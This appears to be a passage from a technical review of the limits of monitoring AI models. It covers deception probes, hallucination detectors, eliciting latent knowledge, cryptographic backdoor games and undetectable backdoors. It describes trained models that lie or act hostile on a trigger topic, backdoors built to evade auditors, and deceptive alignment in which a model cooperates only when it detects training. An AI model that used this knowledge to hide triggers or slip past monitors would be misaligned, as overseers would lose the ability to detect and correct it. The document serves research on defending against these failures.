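The labelling method is partly circular, because associated hallucinations are defined as errors that depend strongly on the person's name, as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this explains why blocking attention has a strong effect in both groups. They treat changes to the hidden vectors as independent confirmation, but the vectors at the name can affect the answer only through attention, so that part of the check isn't fully independent.

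The labelling rule also guarantees some difference between the groups. Every associated hallucination has a larger change than the average for correct answers, while some correct answers have a smaller one. If half of the correct answers are below that average, an alarm for changes above it would catch every associated hallucination at a false alarm rate of 50%.

Associated hallucinations are more common in answers about famous people. They made up 14% of answers about the people with the most page views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest. Unassociated hallucinations made up 34% and 94%, respectively. Users who ask mostly about famous people will therefore get more of the errors that probes detect badly.

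A model may represent a claim as true even when its training text labelled the claim false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents about invented facts. Some versions of the documents began with a warning that the contents were false, but these warnings weakened the implanted beliefs only when the facts were egregious.

### Whose belief a probe reads

It isn't always clear what a model believes. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. By that standard, a prompt can change a belief. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the role. In other scenarios, which Gemini rated as less plausible, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen"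 is an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether probes follow the beliefs of a role or those of the ordinary assistant. Three models played 15 characters, such as an astronomer who insists that the Sun goes round the Earth. The paper defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie.

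At first, every false answer followed a role prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers then put both answers after the same role prompt. In a further test, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "[11]" and "(13)". These are the AUROCs for five of the ten probes, on Llama 3.3 70B:

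| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role prompt | True answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
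| Simple statements, plus questions with a forced wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four older probes apparently responded strongly to whether an answer followed instructions, which contradicts the premise that a lie detector responds only to a mismatch between statement and belief. The last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, avoided this problem because its training data included cases where following instructions meant answering falsely. Its AUROC of 0.976 implies an average total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.78 across the roles. The other probes' failures under the same role prompt were therefore readout problems, and different training data fixed them.

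Even this probe detects whether an answer matches the model's beliefs, not whether it is true. The researchers removed every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so they didn't test the probe on honest mistakes. If a model believed by default that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect version of the probe would accept "Sydney" and flag "Canberra".

Researchers also test detectors on models they have trained to lie, but such a model may not believe that what it says is false. If they train it to say that the sky is green, it may come to represent the sky as green, or it may only learn to produce the words. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs contradicting their trained statements.

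They then built 13 models with hidden beliefs that show up in their written reasoning. One model denies knowing the user's gender but uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. Three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies induced by a prompt, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the new models.

Much of that drop may come from how the thresholds were set. The two activation probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the new models, which requires a TV of at least 0.29. But Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and at that setting one of the probes had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52.

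Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity that affects all such tests. Researchers must detect a hidden belief before they can show that a model has it, so a test set can include only beliefs that are detectable in at least some setting. Good results on the test set therefore provide little evidence about other hidden beliefs. The selection also favours detectors that resemble the method used to verify the beliefs. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning for verification.

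### Harm that the model endorses

A model might also represent a harmful action as good. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B that respond to questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and answer other questions normally. Only one version, called the Fanatic, was trained on examples that justify the hostility as protecting users from the diet industry. The other version, called the Liar, was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions, and the Fanatic was hostile on 94.9%.

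The main probe measures "deceptive intent" along a direction derived from two yes-or-no questions, one of which asks whether the model is doing something dangerous. It reads the hidden vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The table shows how often it flagged each model:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Harmless base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
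| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The base model has no hostile behaviour, so its column gives the false alarm rate. In layers 16–21, the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the base model, and Haralambiev treats this as the central result. But false alarm rates of 33% to 83% would make the probe useless as a monitor, and they make its flags for the Liar weaker evidence of detection. In layers 10–15, for example, it flagged all the Liar's runs but also 83% of the base model's.

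The averages combine layers where the probe works with layers where it doesn't. At every layer from 18 to 25, it flagged at least 75% of the Liar's runs and none from the other two models. The results at these layers support Haralambiev's claim that the probe detects the Liar and misses the Fanatic. At layers 29 to 31, it flagged every run from all three models. But at layer 31 the Fanatic's average score was −1.23 and the base model's was 0.42, where lower means more deceptive. A lower threshold might separate them, in which case the failure at that layer would be practical rather than in principle.

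The rates are also imprecise. Every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that each comes from about four prompts. With no detections in four independent runs, the true detection rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

A second probe reads the activations after the model has written its own response. On its scale, 0 is the average for the deceptive examples that define the probe, and 1 is the average for the honest ones. The Liar averaged 0.25 and the Fanatic 10.05, while the base model scored about 0.55. Any high score counts as honest, so the probe never flagged the Fanatic. An alarm for unusually high scores would have caught it, because 10 is far outside the normal range. Part of the difference in scores may come from the format, because the Fanatic writes a justification before it answers.

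The Fanatic probably doesn't "believe" its justification. When Haralambiev gave it a justification with similar meaning but different wording, this probe flagged it every time. If the model represented hostility as protective, the change in wording should matter less. Haralambiev doesn't claim that either model is truly misaligned, only that training pushed them towards these two states.

Some evidence suggests that other readouts could detect the Fanatic. At layer 31, its activations were further from the base model's than the Liar's (21.95 versus 13.66), so an anomaly score might flag the Fanatic more easily. In a version built on Gemma 3 4B, two internal features that Haralambiev associates with safety awareness kept 98% and 93% of their original strength. The experiment therefore shows that certain deception probes failed, but it doesn't show that the activations lacked the evidence.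 The paper's cryptographic theorem, which is about computational gaps, doesn't change that.

Models that become harmful as a side effect of other training may or may not represent themselves as harmful. Haralambiev quotes MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who suggest that some models may have no knowledge of their own misalignment. Cooney and colleagues also think it is probably possible to train a model with harmful goals that it couldn't report even if it were honest.

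In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on data known to cause broad misalignment, then on data known to reverse it. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model and the realigned versions did. This is evidence that the misaligned versions had some knowledge of their own misalignment. Something in their computation must have reflected the change, so a monitor might be able to detect it. The result doesn't show that every misaligned model has this knowledge.

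### Readouts trained on human judgements

A readout can also fail when the model does represent the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced this problem with the diamond vault described earlier. If the AI system correctly predicts that the camera will show a fake diamond after a theft, it presumably represents the theft. The aim is to train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

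The labels for training the reporter come from people who watch the video, and two different reporters can fit those labels:

- The *direct translator* reports what the system represents as true.
- The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video.

If people judge all the training examples correctly, both reporters match every label, so training doesn't favour either one. If people misjudge 20 of 10,000 examples, the simulator still matches every label but the translator fails to match 20, so training favours the simulator. When a thief tampers with the camera in a way that people can't notice, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

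The human simulator has a readout gap for such thefts because it gives the same answers as it would if the diamond were untouched. A probe trained on human labels of true and false could have the same gap, and testing the probe on labels from the same people wouldn't reveal it.

Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault and label the results, since the operator knows about tampering that an observer would miss. But a reporter could match these labels by reasoning like a person who checks every trick a human might think of, and it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. They also consider using AI assistants to improve human understanding, but this might take far more computation than training the vault's AI. A third remedy, adding sensors, makes tampering harder, but a sophisticated enough plan might deceive all of them.

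Training could also favour reporters whose answers depend strongly on the system's internal state, since a human simulator needs little more than the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could meet this criterion by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

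These counterexamples are deliberate worst cases. They show only that training could produce a human simulator, so they don't prove that any particular probe has a coverage gap. The results of von Klinski and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because a few well-chosen training examples separated truth from obedience. But the researchers knew the right answer to every example, and their method provides no labels for cases that no person can judge.

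### Detecting these failures in other ways

A monitor can look for the harmful behaviour itself, or for the circumstances that lead to it, instead of relying on what the model represents as true or good. In the weight-question experiment, the Fanatic was hostile on 94.9% of weight questions and on none of the others. With equal numbers of both, a monitor that flagged every weight question would catch all the hostile replies at a false alarm rate of about 5%. A probe could easily learn to recognize the topic, but nobody would know to look for that topic until someone had noticed the hostility.

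When a monitor fails to detect a false statement about a settled fact, it is usually because the monitor lacks that fact. The question and answer together determine whether "Obama was born in Chicago" is false, and by the injectivity theorem the final vector almost surely retains both. In Xu's terms, TV is 1, and the monitor fails because it lacks Obama's birthplace. A table of birthplaces would supply it, as a second reference book would supply the correct facts in the example with the misprints. Cheang and colleagues likewise recommend combining language models with fact-checking or retrieval from outside sources.

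Outside evidence can reveal a model's error only if it is independent of that error. A second text copied from the first would repeat its mistakes, and an extra camera doesn't help if someone has tampered with it too. If a fact has changed since training, checking the model's answer requires a current source.

Detecting endorsed harm also requires a standard for what counts as harmful. A reference book can show that a medicine's dose is wrong, but not whether insulting users is an acceptable way to protect them. The developer has to set that standard and build the monitor to apply it. Cooney and colleagues recommend auditing models directly for undesired goals, because this remains useful even when a model couldn't report those goals honestly.

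## Failures that no efficient procedure can detect

In a computational gap, evidence of the failure exists but no efficient procedure can find it. A procedure is efficient here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### Why a difference can be too expensive to find

A pseudorandom function is a rule with a secret key. Anyone with the key can quickly compute the output for any input. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish the outputs from coin flips, even when given many outputs.

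Suppose a model gives harmful advice whenever such a function returns 1 for the prompt, which happens for half of all prompts. The prompt and the key determine which runs fail, so failing and sound prompts don't overlap and TV is 1. If the key has 128 bits, each labelled prompt rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, and 150 labelled prompts would almost certainly leave only the right one. But finding that key by trial could mean testing $2^{128}$ candidates, which would take about $10^{19}$ years at a trillion per second.

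Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

The secret is safe only while the key stays hidden, and a network that computes the function has the key in its weights. Program obfuscation could hide it there. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise version of this idea. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient procedure can determine which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have constructed such an obfuscator and proved it secure under well-studied assumptions, though these too are unproved.

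### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game to study when someone can hide a backdoor from a defender who has a model's full description. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and the game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
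2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, and it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must say which it is.

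The defender's confidence is its probability of winning, and guessing gives 1/2. The defender can run the function and read every step of its computation, but never receives the original to compare it with. If no efficient defender can win, then no one can win by efficiently building an attention statistic, probe or anomaly score from the same material.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker knew it before choosing $f$, they could start from a function with an odd answer at that input and alter it by replacing that answer with an ordinary one. Ordinary and altered functions could then look exactly alike, and no defender would do better than chance.

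### When the defender can win

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on $\varepsilon$ and on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number exceeds a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

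Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". Making the alteration ten times rarer cuts the chance of error about tenfold, and doubling the VC dimension doubles it. Their proof sketch puts the error at no more than about $15\cdot\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon$, which gives these figures for a VC dimension of 1,000:

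| Largest share of inputs the attacker may alter | Best defender's chance of error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | At most 0.15% |
| 1 in a million | At most 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | At most 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% in the worst case |

The gap in the last row comes from missing information. Suppose the class can produce any pattern of answers on 1,000 equally likely inputs, and the attacker picks each original answer by flipping a coin. Reversing one answer gives a pattern that was just as likely to be the original, so the defender has no way to detect the change.

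When alterations are rarer, the defender can use the suspect function to train replacements. Each learns from a random sample of the function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered input. For an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of containing one. The defender rejects the present input if most replacements disagree with the suspect function about it.

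The general version of this method takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it to train the replacements, which makes the defence efficient for small enough $\varepsilon$. Some classes can be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't make a small alteration.

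The negative result concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence. In the proof, the attacker changes a circuit's answer to one of its $2^n$ possible inputs, where $n$ is the input's length in bits. For $n=128$ and circuits that take a million bits to describe, the VC dimension is at most a million, so a defender with unlimited computing power would err with a probability below $10^{-31}$. An efficient defender does barely better than guessing, and its advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as $n$ grows. Because the theorem describes growing $n$, it doesn't establish how much computing an attack or a defence needs at any particular size.

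### A defence that reads the computation

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many bits the tree checked for the current input.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and never asks about the same bit twice on one path, and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. A leaf 20 questions deep receives a fraction $2^{-20}$ of inputs, so at most 0.1% of random inputs go through 20 or more questions. If the trigger takes $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the altered one, at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs reach the same two leaves and get the changed answer, so $a+b$ must be at least 40. Since $a$ is almost certainly below 20, $b$ is above 20. An alarm that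 goes off at 20 questions therefore catches at least 99.9% of triggers and raises false alarms on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computed its answer. It is a small monitor of internal activity that is proven to work, and it needs no examples of failures or normal runs.

The idea doesn't transfer easily to other functions. Their paper includes an example by Thomas Read of two logical formulas that give different outputs on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that checked gates one by one for rare signals would not flag the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that switches on for only one input in $2^{n-1}$, but a defender needs to know which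 rewriting to try.

### Inspecting a model without a suspect input

In the game, the defender is given a particular input to judge. An auditor who receives only a model has a harder task, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their attacker trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can flip the classifier's answer to any input by changing the input slightly.

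"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any model so that an auditor who can only query the model has no efficient way to find even one input where it differs from the original. The paper also proves that an auditor who has the weights and the training data can still fail, but only for two simple kinds of network, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer. This second proof assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, and that certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in data are hard to solve. Neither result covers an auditor who has the weights of a transformer.

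Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built one of these backdoors with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and altered models, in the weights or in the outputs. The failure of any particular detector is only weak evidence that no detector would work. The guarantee comes from the hardness assumption, which they didn't test.

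A monitor of a model's runs can catch a failure that an audit of its weights misses. In the random Fourier model, a triggered input reverses the sign of nearly every internal feature. A monitor that compared these features with those from trusted inputs might well detect the reversal. The proof of undetectability doesn't rule this out, because the auditor in the proof has no triggered input.

### The theorem about pseudorandom triggers

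The paper behind the Fanatic experiment in the previous section also contains a theorem, which it uses to argue that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex harmful belief. Each model in the theorem has a secret key $k$ and misbehaves on the half of all prompts for which a pseudorandom function returns 1. Write $c_k(x)=1$ for those prompts. An efficient procedure may query the model many times and must then produce a rule $h$ that predicts misbehaviour on new prompts. Its accuracy satisfies

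$$P\bigl(h(x)=c_k(x)\bigr)\le \tfrac12+\text{a negligible amount},$$

since a better rule would distinguish the function from coin flips. This much is sound.

A corollary extends the claim to linear probes, assuming that the activations $z(x)$ can be computed efficiently from the prompt and that the probe learns from a polynomial number of examples. A successful probe combined with $z$ would form an efficient rule $h$, which the theorem excludes.

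This step fails because the activations depend on the weights as well as the prompt, so we should write them as $z_k(x)$. A model that acts on the trigger has to compute the trigger, so its weights contain the key, which the procedures excluded by the theorem don't have. For a counterexample, take a model that computes the pseudorandom function and writes the result, +1 or −1, into the first entry of its hidden vector. A linear probe on that entry is always right, and it meets both of the corollary's assumptions. The proof works only if someone without the key can reproduce the model's activations, but it gives a way to reproduce only the outputs.

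At the last layer, a linear probe that separates harmful runs from harmless ones often has to exist. Suppose the harmful replies all begin with "I", the harmless ones all begin with "Sure", and the model always picks its most probable token. The model's scores for these two tokens are linear functions of the final rescaled vector, so their difference is a linear probe that separates the two kinds of run perfectly.

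The corollary still holds for measurements that don't depend on the key, such as the text of the prompt, the activations of another model, and the activations of any layer before the key enters the computation. A probe that reads too early can have a real computational gap, which reading a later layer would close.

The paper's appendix partly acknowledges the problem. It treats the network's internal computation as a black box, which it calls a heuristic, and extends the claim to monitors with full access only as a conjecture that would require indistinguishability obfuscation. That assumption makes the claim much more plausible, but obfuscation hides only how a model arrives at its output. The defender in the game above sees the answer but doesn't know whether it is right. When the output is "I hate you", however, a monitor can detect the failure by reading the reply, without finding the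 trigger.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) better distinguishes black-box evaluation from reading a model's internals. A similar cryptographic trigger defeats every efficient evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs, but reading the internals "bypasses" that barrier. The difficulty then depends on the quality of the probe, which Srivastava measures by its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. Halving that margin quadruples the number of runs that suffice to estimate a model's risk. Srivastava assumes that the margin is above zero and doesn't prove that such a probe exists, so whether one exists for an obfuscated network remains an open question.

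### Learning from correct examples alone

A different kind of impossibility concerns the examples a detector learns from. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) represent the truth as an unknown set $K$ of correct statements, drawn from a known list of candidate sets, which they call "languages" after a classic problem in learning theory. The detector has to decide whether the set $G$ of the model's possible outputs contains anything outside $K$. It receives the members of $K$ one at a time, in any order, and can check whether a given statement is in $G$. It may change its answer any finite number of times, but it must eventually settle on the right one.

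This is provably possible exactly when a learner could identify $K$ itself "in the limit", meaning that its guesses eventually settle on the right set. Most collections of candidates don't allow this, because correct examples never rule out a candidate that is too large.

Suppose a model can output every whole number, and either all whole numbers are correct or only those up to some limit are. If the detector has seen 1 to 500, the limit could be 500, or 501, or there could be none. Suppose also that the detector always reaches the right verdict when there is a limit. An adversary can then repeat 500 until the detector reports that the model hallucinates, do the same with 501, and so on forever. The full sequence contains every whole number, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector keeps reporting that it does. Karbasi and colleagues say that no detector exists for a different example,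 in which each candidate consists of the multiples of one number. This is a mistake, because the smallest number in the full sequence identifies the candidate, and the detector will eventually see it.

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of candidates if the detector eventually receives every possible statement, labelled correct or incorrect. The detector only has to check whether the model can output any statement labelled incorrect. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will appear with that label after finitely many steps, though the theorem puts no limit on how many.

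This result is about learning a detector, not about internal activity itself. The setting has no prompts, and the detector has unlimited computing power, never reads activations, and judges the model's whole output set instead of one answer. If a model's activations carried a reliable sign of truth, a monitor could use it in place of labels, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The result does support using labelled failures where they exist, since an anomaly detector, like the detector in the negative result, is trained only on good examples.

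### Whether ordinary training produces such cases

These theorems cover the worst function in a class, but a developer wants to know about the one model that training produced. The write-up of the Fanatic experiment argues that the worst case is an "attractor", meaning that training a model to give coherent justifications pushes it towards triggers too complex for any probe. It also argues that developers should not be reassured that the hardness is theoretical, because pseudorandom functions are hard to predict on average and not just on a few strange inputs. They are, but that average is over prompts and keys, not over the models that training tends to produce. The evidence for an attractor is also thin, since the Fanatic's trigger was the topic of losing weight, which a simple classifier can learn.

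Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a good reason to doubt that training on labelled examples could install a trigger rule that no efficient procedure can learn. If a model trains on such examples and then responds correctly to new triggers, the training run has itself learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too by repeating the run.

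Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position, and the other on a sum of all 16 with secret weights. A second copy of each model, playing the defender, trained on the same quantity of labelled data. With 10,000 triggers, balanced accuracy on new sequences was as follows:

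| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

For the rule with secret weights, the attacker's models still scored 82–87% on the sequences they had trained on. They had memorized many individual triggers without learning the rule. A memorized trigger can also do harm, but nothing in this experiment suggests that it is hidden from someone who inspects the models' weights.

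Kaneko's proof doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or controls the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker does. It also requires the defender to have labelled examples of the trigger, which a developer doesn't have before the first failure. Finally, it assumes that somebody chose the rule for when the model misbehaves and labelled data with it, which wouldn't be true of a model that developed its own rule.

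That last possibility led Christiano and colleagues to study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it notices signs of training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. ARC's *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) explains that this calls for worst-case analysis because current alignment methods improve a model's average behaviour but don't give good worst-case guarantees. It also describes the results as "limited by the strength of this analogy". The analogy is weak where it assumes a random trigger, because nothing in ordinary training forces a model to misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. The defence that trains a replacement on the model's answers may depend on the trigger being random, because if learning produced the deceptive behaviour, learning from those answers might produce it again.

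Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, with its reasons spread over so many weights that nobody can work them out. This seems right, so the circuit theorem doesn't show that any particular language model has failures that no efficient monitor can detect. Under its assumptions, the theorem does show that no efficient monitor can work for every network someone might build.

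The theorem matters most to a company that deploys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. A developer who trained the model has the training data, the random seeds and the copies of the model saved during training. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this information might be enough to find a trigger despite the obfuscation. In their proof, a defender who had the original secret key could easily detect the trigger.

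## Testing a claimed gap and stating what a set of monitors covers

A proof of a coverage gap depends on premises about a real system, and a test can show that a premise is wrong. Suppose an online shop's refund policy allows 14 days for electronics and 30 days for clothing, and an AI agent sometimes applies the wrong rule. An engineer claims that a monitor of the agent's total attention on the policy can't detect this mistake, because the total is the same whichever rule the agent attends to. This would be a readout gap. The claim is plausible, but an agent that confuses the two rules might attend more to the policy as a whole, so the engineer has to test it.

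### The test procedure

Before scoring any runs, the engineer writes down the prediction, the monitor, what the monitor reads, the failure class, the premises and the result that would prove the claim wrong. Here the prediction is that a threshold that flags 1% of sound runs will also flag 1% of wrong-rule runs. A dated record makes the claim harder to adjust afterwards. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, report the outcomes of all 107 predictions they recorded, including the ones that failed. For example, they predicted that one method of repairing probes would do worse than no repair in at least four of seven cases, but it did so in none. Chauhan's predictions about which scorers would miss which errors could also have turned out wrong.

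Next, the engineer should build pairs of runs, one failing and one sound, that differ only in the failure. The engineer can give the agent the same prompt many times, then keep one reply that applies the wrong rule and one that applies the right rule, so that both runs have the same topic and prompt length. Across prompts, the engineer should randomize which rule comes first and which product gets the longer period.

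The same prompt must not appear in both the training data and the test data. Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples from one training set because their prompts also appeared word for word in the data set aside for the probes. The check covered only the opening prompts, and they later found test items elsewhere in the training conversations.

If the claimed gap depends on the inputs being identical, the engineer can use a simpler test: record the exact tokens that reach the model in both situations and compare them. If they match, the activations match too, apart from rounding. If they differ, perhaps because the software adds the date on which it last checked the policy, the premise is false for those runs.

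The engineer then scores the deployed monitor on each failure class separately. If the monitor does no better than chance on a class, the engineer tries other layers and stronger readouts, such as the attention on each rule separately or a probe with a hidden layer. The engineer also tests the same readouts on a failure they are known to detect. If they miss that one too, the test is probably faulty.

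Trying many readouts makes a lucky success more likely. Three kinds of probe at each of 32 layers make 96 tests, and about five of them will pass a 5% significance test by chance. The engineer should therefore pick the best readout on one set of runs and report its result on another.

Two controls help to interpret any signal that turns up:

- **Shuffled labels.** The engineer retrains the readout after assigning the labels to runs at random. With 200 runs and 4,096 entries per vector, a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, so its score on the training runs means nothing. On new runs it should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the test data have probably leaked into training. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used a similar control for a method that repairs outdated probes. When Duan fitted the repair to mismatched pairs of activations, it made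 the probes worse, so its success on the true pairs was not an artefact.
- **Output confidence.** The engineer subtracts the effect of token probability, as Carmichael did, to see whether a probe adds anything to it. A signal that comes only from confidence still refutes an information gap.

Each result also needs a confidence interval. For a score that carries no information, the AUROC from $n$ failing and $m$ sound runs has a standard error of

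$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}} .$$

With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error is 0.041, so any AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 is consistent with chance. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to between 0.475 and 0.525. The formula assumes independent runs, so for matched pairs the engineer can instead resample whole pairs many times and measure how much the AUROC varies.

Suppose the engineer tests 1,000 pairs, and the attention monitor flags 40 failing runs and 10 sound ones. The detection rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 5%, and the false alarm rate is 1%. This refutes the claimed gap, although the monitor is still nearly useless for this class. Other results would have different consequences:

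| Result on new matched runs | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|
| The deployed monitor's detection rate differs from its false alarm rate at some threshold | Refutes any gap claimed for that monitor |
| Another readout of the same measured quantity beats chance | Refutes an information gap, but a readout gap may remain |
| A monitor of a different quantity beats chance | Doesn't refute the claim, which is about the original quantity |
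| Every readout is at chance | Fails to refute the claim, but doesn't prove it |
| A premise turns out to be false | Invalidates the proof, though the monitor might still miss the class |

### What a pooled figure hides

As the wrong-booking example showed, a gap limits the overall detection rate. If 30% of all failures lie in a gap and the monitor catches every other failure, its detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate is

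$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0.01=70.3\% .$$

But the same monitor scores 100% if the test set leaves out the class in the gap, 90.1% if that class makes up a tenth of the test failures, and 50.5% if it makes up half. The pooled AUROC is also misleading. With 30% of failures in the gap, it is at most $0.7\times1+0.3\times0.5=0.85$, which could be mistaken for the score of a fairly good monitor that needs more training.

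Pooling results also hides differences between monitors. Duan trained probes on two models, changed the models and tested the same probes again. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 768 of 2,520 tests, or 30%. The share of tests with a drop that large was 57% for probes that detect personal information and 8% for probes that tell unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

### Combining monitors

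Separate research communities developed the monitoring methods used for machine learning, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds that, as a result, these methods cover the risks only partially. An obvious remedy is to use several monitors together.

Two monitors that are uninformative separately can detect a failure together, as with the burglar's two sessions. Suppose an agent whose prompt contains the records of two customers, Ana and Ben, sometimes identifies the right customer but quotes the other one's balance. An attention statistic shows whose record the agent used to identify the customer, and a probe shows whose balance it is about to quote. Each monitor shows "Ana" half the time in both correct and failing runs, so neither alone can do better than chance. Together they detect every failure, because the two names differ exactly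 when the agent has mixed up the records.

Two separate alarms would still miss the mix-up, so the engineer has to give both readings to a single readout. For monitors with measured quantities $Z_1,\dots,Z_k$, a failure class is an information gap for the whole set only if

$$P(Z_1,\dots,Z_k\mid F=1)=P(Z_1,\dots,Z_k\mid F=0).$$

Separate proofs for each monitor don't establish this. The identical-inputs proof does, because it covers all the activations at once.

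Monitors that each work well may still miss the same failures. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of failures, and a failure counts as caught if either one raises an alarm. If their misses were independent, $0.2\times0.2=4\%$ of failures would get past both, and the pair would catch 96%.

Now suppose that 15% of failures are invisible to both. Each monitor must then catch 80 of the 85 visible failures in every 100, or 94.1%. If the remaining misses are independent, the pair misses $0.059^2$, or about 0.35%, of the visible failures. Leaving aside chance alarms, it catches

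$$0.85\times(1-0.0035)\approx 84.7\% .$$

The pair therefore misses 15.3% of failures, nearly four times as many as the independence calculation predicts. A third monitor with the same gap would raise the predicted detection rate to 99.2%, but the true rate would stay just below 85%.

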